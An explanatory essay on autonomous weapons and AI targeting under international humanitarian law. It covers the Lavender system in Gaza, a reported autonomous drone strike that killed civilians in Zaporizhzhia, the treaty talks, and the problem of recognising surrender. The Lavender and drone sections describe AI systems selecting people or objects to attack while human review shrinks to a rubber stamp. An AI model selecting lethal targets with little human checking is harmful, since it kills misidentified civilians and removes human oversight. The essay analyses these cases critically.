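# Can machines judge whom it is right to attack in war? Combatants, coerced civilians and the comparison with soldiers

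## What a targeting decision involves and who may lawfully be attacked

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, is the body of treaties and custom that governs how people may fight wars. It permits attacks on some people and forbids attacks on others. Soldiers and commanders must work out who falls into which group, often quickly and with poor information. Armed forces now use software for parts of this work. Some programs propose targets to an officer, who then decides. Some weapons, once a person activates them, select and strike a target without further human intervention. Whether machines can do this work, and whether anyone should let them, depends a good deal on what it involves.

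### A truck at a checkpoint

In an invented but ordinary case, soldiers hold a checkpoint on the road into a contested town. At dusk a pickup truck comes round the bend faster than the cars before it and passes the first warning sign without slowing. The soldiers can see a driver, a passenger, and a tarpaulin over something in the back. They have perhaps ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The driver may belong to an armed group and have a bomb under the tarpaulin. He may be a farmer whose brakes are failing. Or he may be a civilian carrying a bomb because the group is holding his son and has told him to drive.

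The soldiers need to know who the driver is and what he is doing. If he is attacking them, it may matter whether he is doing so freely. They need some idea of who else their fire would hurt, including the passenger. They also have to decide whether to shoot at all, since firing a warning shot or taking cover might be enough.

A uniform would help identify the driver, and a camera or radar can measure his speed and direction. Nothing visible from the barrier shows whether he is a willing bomber or a frightened father, because both would drive the same truck towards the same men at the same speed. The law gives this difference less weight than many people would expect. On the usual reading, a civilian loses protection by joining in the fighting, and the fact that he was threatened does not by itself restore it. The difference is much harder to disregard morally, because the father is also a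 victim of the armed group.

### Status, conduct and doubt

A person can become a lawful target because of his status or his conduct. A combatant is a member of a state's armed forces, other than medical and religious personnel. The enemy may attack him because of that status alone, even when he is asleep in barracks. The equivalent in a non-state armed group is a fighter, a member whose continuing role is to take part in combat. He may be attacked for as long as he keeps that role.

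Everyone else is a civilian, and nobody may direct an attack at a civilian unless that person is taking a direct part in hostilities. This means, roughly, doing something designed to help one side by harming the other. Civilians who do this lose their protection only while they are doing it.

A person in any of these categories becomes hors de combat, French for "out of the fight", once he has surrendered or fallen into enemy hands, or when wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave him defenceless. Attacking him is then unlawful, whatever he was doing a minute earlier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body whose readings of IHL are influential but do not bind states, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that a person's status can change within seconds.

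Whether the soldiers may shoot the driver of the truck depends on which category he belongs to. If he is a fighter, they may shoot him even if the truck is empty. If he is the farmer, they may not target him, even if his driving alarms them. If he is the father, he is a civilian, so whether they may target him depends on whether the truck carries a bomb, and any loss of protection lasts only while he is taking part in the attack.

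Three rules then govern the attack itself.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. No military gain, however large, can justify aiming at a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting.

Once a target is found to be lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. So even if the soldiers confirm that the driver is a bomber, they must still consider the passenger. The rule does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, though some armed forces set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve a strike.

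Precautions are duties of care before and during an attack. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of this law, assigns several of these duties to those who plan or decide on an attack. At the checkpoint, precautions might mean a sign further up the road, a floodlight, or a shot at the tyres.

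None of these rules requires anyone to attack. A soldier who may lawfully shoot the driver may also hold his fire, and sometimes he should.

The soldiers will often not know which category a person belongs to. When there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires the attacker to treat him as one. Not every state has accepted the treaty (the United States has signed but never ratified it), and the rule does not specify how much doubt is enough. The ICRC describes assessing the circumstances to see whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. This standard is meant for a person exercising judgement and sets no percentage, so anyone building it into software would have to choose one.

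As worded, the presumption also settles only a person's status. A soldier who presumes that the driver is a civilian must still judge whether the driver is about to blow him up.

### Weapons that strike and software that advises

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, it strikes when its sensors detect something (heat, shape, movement, a radar return) that matches a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing the weapon should hit. The technology can be simple. Landmines meet the definition, as do the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. A drone that only steers itself, or that locks on to a target an operator has already picked, does not meet it.

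GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the United Nations expert group on the subject, uses a slightly different formula. It describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. The extra verb, "identify", arguably excludes a simple pressure mine, which goes off under whatever steps on it without identifying it.

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or analyses targets for a person who decides on the attack. It may use the same sensors and image recognition as an autonomous weapon, but the two differ in when a person makes the last decision.

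Suppose the checkpoint had decision-support software. A screen would mark the truck as a probable threat, and a soldier would have his ten seconds to agree or not. If the army had instead installed a gun turret that fires on any vehicle crossing a line above a certain speed, the last human judgement would be an officer's decision to switch the turret on at noon, hours before the truck appeared, when he knew nothing about the driver.

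The ICRC bases its legal analysis on this gap in time. It accepts that opinions differ on when an attack by such a weapon begins, but argues that it begins at activation, because only people can make the assessments that IHL requires and activation is their last chance to make them. On this view, the officer must be satisfied in advance that every strike the turret might carry out while it is on would be lawful. That is manageable if only incoming missiles can trigger the weapon, but close to impossible if people can, since a person's legal position may change several times between noon and dusk.

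### What is in use

The checkpoint problem does not arise for most autonomous weapons in service. The ICRC reported in October 2025 that armed forces generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use the weapons where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and human operators watch almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and states wrote special treaties about them because of the harm they had done.

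This picture may be out of date. The ICRC cites a working paper from 2015 for its point about supervised defensive systems, and it lists trends in the opposite direction, including swarms and a widening range of targets. Ten months later, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) described autonomous weapons as "here – and spreading fast".

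On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) relays the findings of a New York Times investigation into the strike. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones of this type used in the attacks on the city carried cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each, but had no antennas through which an operator could steer them. The minicomputer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and its code, which they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a chosen place, such as a petrol station, and that the software picks the exact object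 to hit, such as a propane tank, as the drone approaches.

The physical evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. Reports also differ on what made the deaths a first. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls them the first of their kind that Ukraine has documented, while Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe they are the first caused by Russia with no human in the loop. Until now, according to Meduza, both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, and no deaths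 have been reported so far.

If the account is right, the strike departs from both parts of the pattern the ICRC described, because a petrol station is not a military object in the way that a radar is, and there were civilians beside it. But the software had a small share in the decision. A person chose a petrol station in a city, and a pilot flying the drone by hand to the same spot could have killed the same three people. The autonomy removed the chance for someone to look through the camera at the last moment and turn the drone away. Nothing in the reported findings suggests that the software checked who was standing near the tank.

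### The treaty talks

No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result.

On 4 September 2026, after three years' work, the convention's expert group adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed the contents at a preparatory meeting the following week: a description of the weapons, a statement that IHL applies to them together with related prohibitions, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime, and provisions on responsibility. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. The group agreed all this "without prejudging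 its nature", meaning that it did not decide whether the text would be binding. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and late changes, some of them fundamental.

An earlier draft, from July, already had two gaps that bear on whom a machine may attack. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The draft had also dropped a clause that limited the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wants that clause back because other objects can change their legal status. For example, a civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The Zaporizhzhia strike, as the investigators describe it, would have violated the missing clause, but not a ban on targeting people, because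 the software was looking for objects.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Support for going further looked broad beforehand. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries backed a UN resolution on 29 October, and the ICRC interprets that vote as a call to negotiate an instrument. Brazil, Austria and five other states wanted formal negotiations on binding rules but did not get them. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries favoured binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

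The conference instead gave an expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which called the result a "watered-down mandate". Until at least 2028, then, the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions will be the main law governing autonomous weapons.

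### Positions on handing over the decision

Russia told the September meeting that existing law is enough, that these weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and confine the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. Some defenders of automation would let a machine make the decision wherever it wrongly kills fewer people than soldiers do. Some critics answer that no machine can judge what a general rule requires in a particular case, at least when people's lives are at stake. Others object that when a machine kills the wrong person, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Some think that only a human being should decide to kill another, even if the machine would make no more mistakes.

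## How a system labels a person as a fighter

Whether a person is a fighter depends on their role in an armed group, which no sensor measures. Cameras can record what the person wears and carries, and phone networks can record whom they call and where they sleep. Software that labels people as fighters has to infer their role from records like these, and the steps are much the same whether the result is a name on an officer's screen or a shot from a drone.

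### From data to a label

The system's input may be video, thermal images, phone and payment records, or reports from informers. Software reduces this input to features, which are facts it can compare across people, such as "is holding a long thin object" or "has changed phones twice this year".

Simpler systems compare these features with a target profile that people wrote in advance, such as a camouflage pattern together with the outline of a rifle. For a learned system, developers instead supply records of people they already believe to be fighters. The program works out which features set those people apart, then scores everyone else on how closely they resemble that group. Somebody picks a threshold, and everyone who scores above it is labeled a fighter. The label puts a person on a list in decision-support software, while in an autonomous weapon it triggers the strike.

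People make many of the choices that lead a system to label someone a fighter. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes how NATO doctrine treats target selection as a long process in which staff narrow a pool of candidates stage by stage. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will take over only some late steps, such as matching an object against a profile, because a weapon carries far less processing capacity than a headquarters.

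The features are proxies for status, and some are better than others. A uniform is a good one, since soldiers wear it partly so that others can tell them from civilians. Many armed groups have no uniform, so software has to rely on weaker signs. If such a group were holding the son of the man in the truck, its commander might call the father every evening for a week and then move him to a house near the checkpoint, which would make the father's phone records look like a recruit's.

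A learned system also reproduces the judgements of whoever labelled its examples. If the analysts counted an armed group's traffic policemen as fighters, the program will flag other people whose lives resemble a traffic policeman's. A test may not reveal the problem if the same analysts mark the answers, because they will count every policeman the program flags as a success.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

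Suppose an army screens 10,000 men, of whom 200 are fighters, using software that correctly labels 90% of fighters and 90% of non-fighters. It flags 180 of the fighters and 980 of the 9,800 non-fighters. So despite its 90% accuracy, only 15.5% of the 1,160 men it flags are fighters.

The result improves quickly if the software mislabels fewer non-fighters. In each row below, it still identifies 180 of the 200 fighters.

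| Share of non-fighters cleared | Non-fighters flagged | Total flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 980 | 1,160 | 15.5% |
| 99% | 98 | 278 | 64.7% |
| 99.8% | about 20 | about 200 | about 90% |

Someone who calls a program "90% accurate" might mean that it catches 90% of fighters, that it clears 90% of everyone else, that it labels 90% of all the men correctly, or that 90% of the people it flags are fighters. The program in the top row meets the first three descriptions exactly but falls far short of the fourth. A program that cleared everybody would find no fighters but still label 98% of these men correctly.

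The share of flagged people who are fighters matters most to a man on the list, and it depends on whom the army screens. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were fighters, the program in the top row would flag 2,600 people, and 69% of them would be fighters, with no change to its code. An army that tests its software in a district with a high concentration of fighters will overestimate this share for the rest of the city.

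With a lower threshold, the system identifies more fighters, but the people it adds to the list resemble known fighters less than those already on it, so a larger proportion of them will usually be labelled wrongly.

### Lavender

The fullest public account of such a system in use comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six served in the war that began in October 2023 and had worked directly with AI that generated targets.

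By their account, Lavender used mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The number of people listed as suspected militants depended on the threshold score and peaked at 37,000, about 1.6% of the population. Most of them were supposedly junior.

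Two other systems worked alongside it. Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said it produced 100 targets in a day during the fighting of May 2021, where the military had once produced 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that this counts proposals, not strikes. "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home, which the air force could then bomb.

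Lavender's exact inputs remain unclear. +972 Magazine took its examples from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book recommends building a "target machine" of this kind but doesn't name Lavender. Its signs that someone is a militant include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a war, people flee, lose their phones and lend them to relatives, so signs that may have been useful in peacetime appear throughout the population. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

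Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, according to the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who wrote a paper on the program with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and discussed it in netzpolitik.org's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Developers start with a few confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The program then scores people by how closely they resemble the confirmed cases. Because the data include no confirmed civilians, developers cannot use them to count how many civilians the program wrongly flags, so someone has to check names by hand.

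One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the confirmed cases. Descriptions of Lavender's score are also loose. The magazine describes it as the likelihood that someone is active in a military wing, *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) as the likelihood that he poses a threat, and Woodcock as the probability of membership in militant groups or closeness to them. The legal test for a fighter is whether his continuing role is to take part in combat, and a militant's brother can be close to the group without ever having held a gun.

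The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. The staff judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. This 90% is a share of the people flagged, so the 15.5% from the example above does not apply to Lavender. The sample was not obviously too small either, because with 300 names, chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points in either direction.

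Affiliation includes people who do not fight, and the figure held only for the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of an operative at times included police and civil defence workers. None of the officers mentioned drawing a new sample for the longer lists. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

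B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on the human check of each name, just enough to make sure that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women. He called himself "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one that he had given to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to sons or brothers caused most of Lavender's mistakes, and that the new owner would die in his house with his family.

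He still defended the method. He had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he said everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this. They told the magazine that no such kill list existed, that the tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In June 2024 they published a longer explanation (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, which describes the tools as the sort of data processing that militaries and organisations use worldwide. According to the summary in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, the IDF describes Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says that an entry in it does not by itself make anyone a lawful target.

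Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software combines intelligence and a person approves the result. They conflict over what that person was required to do and what the person did. The IDF describe an independent examination, while the officers say that for junior targets the only check was of the target's sex. An official statement of the rules does not establish what happened in the target rooms.

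The officers' accounts also do not quite match. By one account, the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Either approved automatic use lasted a very short time, or officers relied on the lists before they had permission, or some of the dates are wrong.

Little evidence has emerged since then to settle the matter. Woodcock and Rehak concluded in June 2026 that the use of Lavender gravely and systematically violated international law. But they relied particularly on Abraham's reporting, along with work by the Associated Press, so their paper does not independently confirm what he was told. The 10% error rate still comes from the sources' description of an internal check, which no outsider has audited.

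According to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a later +972 article claims that whenever the military killed someone the algorithm had flagged, it recorded that person as a terrorist. TRT is Turkey's state broadcaster and writes about Israel with open hostility, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, the military's own records could not show which of these people it had killed by mistake.

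### What an attacker must verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. Sari notes that this duty is also part of customary law, so it binds states such as Israel that have not joined the treaty. Neither this duty nor the presumption that a doubtful person is a civilian sets a required percentage of certainty. Nathan Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, cites the Rendulic Rule, which came out of a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, the law judges a commander on his assessment of the information reasonably available to him at the time, not with hindsight.

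The duty therefore concerns effort at least as much as probability. Two officers may each be 90% sure that a man is a fighter. One has checked everything he could in the time he had. The other could have spent an hour finding out who was now using the phone, but did not. The second officer is in a much weaker legal position.

The statistical approach that the Lavender sources described is not unlawful merely because it has an error rate, since human analysts make errors too, even if nobody counts them. Nothing obliged the army to attack 37,000 people, though it might argue that it could not feasibly investigate that many. It chose a volume of attacks that left no time for checking. The attacks were also seldom urgent. A soldier at a checkpoint may have ten seconds to decide about an approaching truck, but a junior militant asleep at home will usually still be a militant the next day, so there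 is time to check.

Sari divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what it means in law, and making sure that the person or object about to be hit is the one it describes. He is writing about autonomous weapons, but the duty covers any attack, and his division shows where the process at Lavender went wrong, if the officers are right. The military gathered an enormous amount of information. It assessed reliability once, on a sample, rather than for each name. The legal decision was largely made when somebody chose whom to count as an operative in the training data. The last part failed altogether when a phone had changed hands.

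Autonomous weapons also raise a problem of timing. The ICRC wants the officer to settle the legal questions when activating the weapon, but Sari argues that the officer cannot settle all of them then, because the duty to verify applies to the actual target and continues until someone or something has identified it. Proportionality has to wait as well, since nobody can weigh an attack's harm against the target before knowing what the target is.

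In Sari's view, either the weapon or a person watching must do some of the verification after launch. That share may be small when the targets are warships on the open sea, but it is nearly all of the verification when they are men in a town.

### Does distinction set a standard for weapons?

Wood argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks, and that people carry out attacks. He therefore thinks critics often hold autonomous weapons to a standard that isn't in the law when they argue that using one breaches this principle because the weapon cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. A bomb cannot tell them apart at all, yet a commander may lawfully drop one on a military target if he respects the rules on precautions and proportionality. In Wood's view, an autonomous weapon only executes a process that a person started.

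He adds that much of the work is easier than critics suppose. In a war between regular armies, it often requires only recognising a tank or an enemy uniform, which he says machines can already do.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, including cleaners and secretaries, and Wood stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can either destroy the building with a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises combat dress very well but weapons only fairly well. The drone will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians.

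An obvious objection is that the drone picks out the cleaners and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that nobody has broken the law at any point. The drone cannot break it, because it is not an agent. The commander aimed at a command centre, as he would have with the bomb, and he expects fewer civilians to die. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone and in this case must, since the law requires him to choose the less harmful means.

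This is a convincing argument against banning all autonomous weapons on grounds of distinction, and it is hard to claim that the cleaners would be better off if the building were bombed. But the example depends on the attacker having verified that the building is a military target before the drone takes off, and all the drone's mistakes happen inside that target.

With a list of people, there is no such building. When an officer approves a strike on a man at home because of his score, the man is the target. If he turns out to be a civil defence worker, his death was not incidental to an attack on a military objective, because there was no such objective. The strike may still have been an honest mistake, but that depends on whether the officer did what was feasible to check. Wood's question about who broke the law, and when, is fairly easy to answer here, because the officer broke it when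 he approved a name he had not properly checked. So if distinction governs attacks and not weapons, the users of a system like Lavender are answerable for each strike.

The comparison with the bomb does not apply here either. Wood's commander will attack the command centre with either a bomb or a drone, and the drone spares some of the people inside. But an officer with a list of suspected junior militants can also take a man off it, or find out more about him first.

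Even the command centre is a weaker example if Sari is right that the duty to verify applies to the actual target. Wood treats the building as the target throughout, but the drone goes from room to room selecting people, and each person it selects is arguably a target whom somebody has to verify. On that reading, the attacker has not finished verifying when he launches the drone, and he knows it will get several of the remaining decisions wrong.

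Wood is more cautious about wars in which fighters wear no uniform. He accepts that it will probably be impossible in practice to tell them from civilians when there is no fighting, and says that soldiers face the same problem. He would therefore treat people as civilians and hold fire until they take a direct part in the fighting. A machine could then check whether a person has a weapon and how they are using it. He admits that it would miss lookouts and people who phone in mortar strikes, and a conservative program would leave them alone unless it had conclusive evidence. This rule is far stricter than requiring a score above a threshold, and it would not allow an attack on a man asleep in his house.

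## Reading conduct, intention and surrender

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood proposes holding fire until a civilian takes a direct part in the fighting, so the decision depends on what a person is doing. A camera can film conduct but not a person's role in an armed group. But conduct changes faster than status and still needs interpreting. A farmer becomes a lawful target when he plants a roadside bomb, and a soldier stops being one when a wound knocks him unconscious.

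*The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (Winter, 2020) divides what the law requires here into observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation. Suppose a soldier bends down with a rifle in his hands. Someone has to see him (observation), identify the object as a rifle and the movement as bending (recognition), and work out whether he is surrendering or taking aim (judgement). A machine might do the first two well and still get the third wrong.

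### When a civilian takes a direct part

The treaties use the phrase "direct part in hostilities" without defining it. The ICRC held five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, and then published its own reading, which not all the experts shared. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, written by ICRC legal adviser Melzer (2009), sets out three criteria. A civilian loses protection only if their act meets all three.

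To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack. The harm need not occur, so a bomb attack counts even if the bomb fails to explode. The act need not be violent either. Clearing the enemy's mines and tapping its high command's phones both meet the threshold. Cutting off a town's electricity does not if it has no military effect, though it may break other rules.

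Direct causation requires the harm to follow in one causal step from the act itself or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. A lookout at an ambush meets this test even if the ambush would have worked without him. Someone who brings food to troops under fire does not, even when standing beside them. Distance from the fighting, which a sensor can easily measure, is therefore a poor guide to who is taking part.

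Belligerent nexus requires the act to be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Melzer distinguishes this purpose from motive. He judges purpose by verifiable facts and considers the person's state of mind only in rare cases, so even a civilian who acts under threat may lose protection. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine motives in a split second. If the purpose remains in doubt, the attacker must presume the person is protected.

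Melzer applies these criteria to a civilian who drives an ammunition truck. If he is delivering shells to an active gun position at the front, he is almost certainly part of the combat operation and has lost his protection from attack. He keeps that protection if he is driving shells from a factory to a port, because he is too far removed from their use. The enemy may still attack the truck, which is a military objective, but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging proportionality.

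A program with an up-to-date map of gun positions could classify many such drivers correctly. It would have more trouble with a driver who unloads at a depot ten kilometres behind the line, because whether he may be attacked depends on what other people plan to do with the shells.

Theft is harder to judge because thieves with different intentions can act in the same way. The ICRC imagines a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them for his own profit, he is a criminal and nobody may attack him as a participant in the fighting. If he is stealing them for the enemy, he may be attacked while he does it.

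The ICRC lists intent among the things an attacker has to assess in cases like this, which is looser than Melzer's wording. Under his wording, someone has to find out whether a member of the armed group is waiting outside with a van, or whether weapons from earlier thefts have been found with the group, but nobody has to know what the thief is thinking. Software could help to connect such facts if it had them, but a camera on the fence would not supply them, however good its image recognition.

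Melzer's other examples produce similar pairs.

| What a camera could record | The person takes a direct part if | The person keeps protection if |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians block a road that government troops need | they want to delay the troops while insurgents withdraw | they are fleeing the fighting |
| Civilian workers load bombs onto an aircraft | the aircraft will use them in an attack the next day | the aircraft will carry them to another storehouse |
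| A villager shoots at soldiers | he is helping the other side | he is defending himself against soldiers who have come to loot and kill |

The period in which a civilian has no protection includes military preparation for the particular act and the journeys there and back. It ends when he has physically separated himself from the operation, for instance by hiding his weapon and resuming other activities. He then regains his protection, but loses it again if he joins another attack. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". It caused some controversy among the ICRC's experts because it makes the task of the soldiers facing him harder. Melzer defends it by arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next.

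So if a drone films a man planting a bomb and follows him home, he remains a target on the way, even though he is walking away from the enemy. Melzer warns against confusing this kind of withdrawal with surrender. Once the man has returned and put his tools away, the footage no longer justifies an attack, unless it is part of the evidence that he has become a fighter.

### Surrender and incapacity

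Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people who are hors de combat if they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Someone who surrenders must clearly express the intention to do so. The rule also covers people whom the attacker should have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances, so an attacker who fails to notice a surrender may still have broken the rule.

No treaty specifies how to surrender. Even the white flag is ambiguous. According to the ICRC, Belgium, France, Cameroon and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it as a request to talk. An American unit and a French one could therefore interpret the same flag differently, and a weapon built by one ally and lent to another would apply its maker's interpretation.

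Many soldiers who surrender have no white flag. A man lowering his rifle to put it down and raise his hands makes some of the same movements as a man about to bring it to his shoulder. Wounded soldiers are no easier to read. One may lie still, another may thrash in pain, and a third may crawl towards the enemy's line because the nearest medic is there, which from above could look like an attempt to get within range.

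### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) grants that machines will be able to tell military targets from civilian ones in some kinds of warfare. He argues that they may still be unable to recognise surrender, and gives two reasons.

The first is perception. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might find enemy soldiers by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This could work quite well for finding armed people, but a man who has just laid his rifle at his feet and put up his hands would still match the description, because the rifle is still within half a metre of him. The weapon would also need to recognise that he had put the rifle down.

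Parts of this argument are dated. Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not yet reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in varied surroundings. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently used a cheap minicomputer to pick out its target as it approached. Spotting a pair of raised hands in good light may no longer be much harder than that, though smoke, rubble and darkness would still make it harder.

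His other reason is context, and it applies however good the camera is. Signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender comes down to recognising several intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, intend the enemy to notice this, and intend his signal to be so clear that it would be unreasonable to miss it. A sincere signal of this kind not only reports a decision but is itself the surrender, just as saying "I promise" is itself the promise. It turns a lawful target into a protected person.

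Feigning surrender to gain an advantage is perfidy, which the law forbids because it makes soldiers less willing to trust later offers of surrender. If a weapon held its fire whenever someone raised his hands, enemy soldiers could raise their hands until it flew past and then go back to fighting. If it instead ignored the next signal from soldiers who had tricked it, it would have to judge correctly both that the first surrender was false and that the new one was too.

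A drone that cannot take prisoners adds to the difficulty. Sparrow thinks that soldiers who surrender to a machine, with nobody nearby to take them into custody, could rightfully rejoin the war after a reasonable time. But if that became common, each side might treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

Sparrow considers several ways around the problem. A human controller could approve every strike, but the system would then no longer be autonomous, and it would be useless wherever the enemy had jammed its communications. Forces could carry electronic beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal, which is plausible for ships and aircraft but much less so for insurgents. Armies could rely on the beacons only if they agreed that no other signal counted as surrender, which would be disastrous for a soldier whose beacon had broken.

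He is most hopeful about confining autonomous weapons to settings where surrender follows a recognisable routine. A surrendering tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Surrender is least routine for infantry in a city or a jungle.

How long the weapon operates on its own also matters. Sparrow says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch, at one of a few targets that a person is already watching. A heavy torpedo may travel for up to forty minutes, and if the ship surrenders in that time, he regards its sinking as a tragedy but not a war crime, because whoever fired the torpedo had checked the target beforehand. A weapon on a "long leash" might patrol a large area and attack vessels that nobody had looked at. The gun turret at the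 checkpoint never moves, but it is also on a long leash because it is switched on at noon and still active at dusk.

Sparrow argues that the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person whose life is at stake. If so, a commander cannot justify letting a weapon operate with little supervision by pointing out that very few of the targets are likely to have surrendered, because nobody has checked whether each particular person has. He also suggests that such weapons may conflict with the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, since the commander knows that some people will try to surrender and fail. He leaves open whether that ban requires armies to preserve the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it on purpose.

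### Enemies who pose no threat

Wood has also written about people who are out of the fight without having surrendered. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) deals mainly with the other two routes to protection in Article 41, being in the enemy's power and being incapacitated. Umbrello and Wood do not answer Sparrow directly, but their argument changes what a machine would have to recognise.

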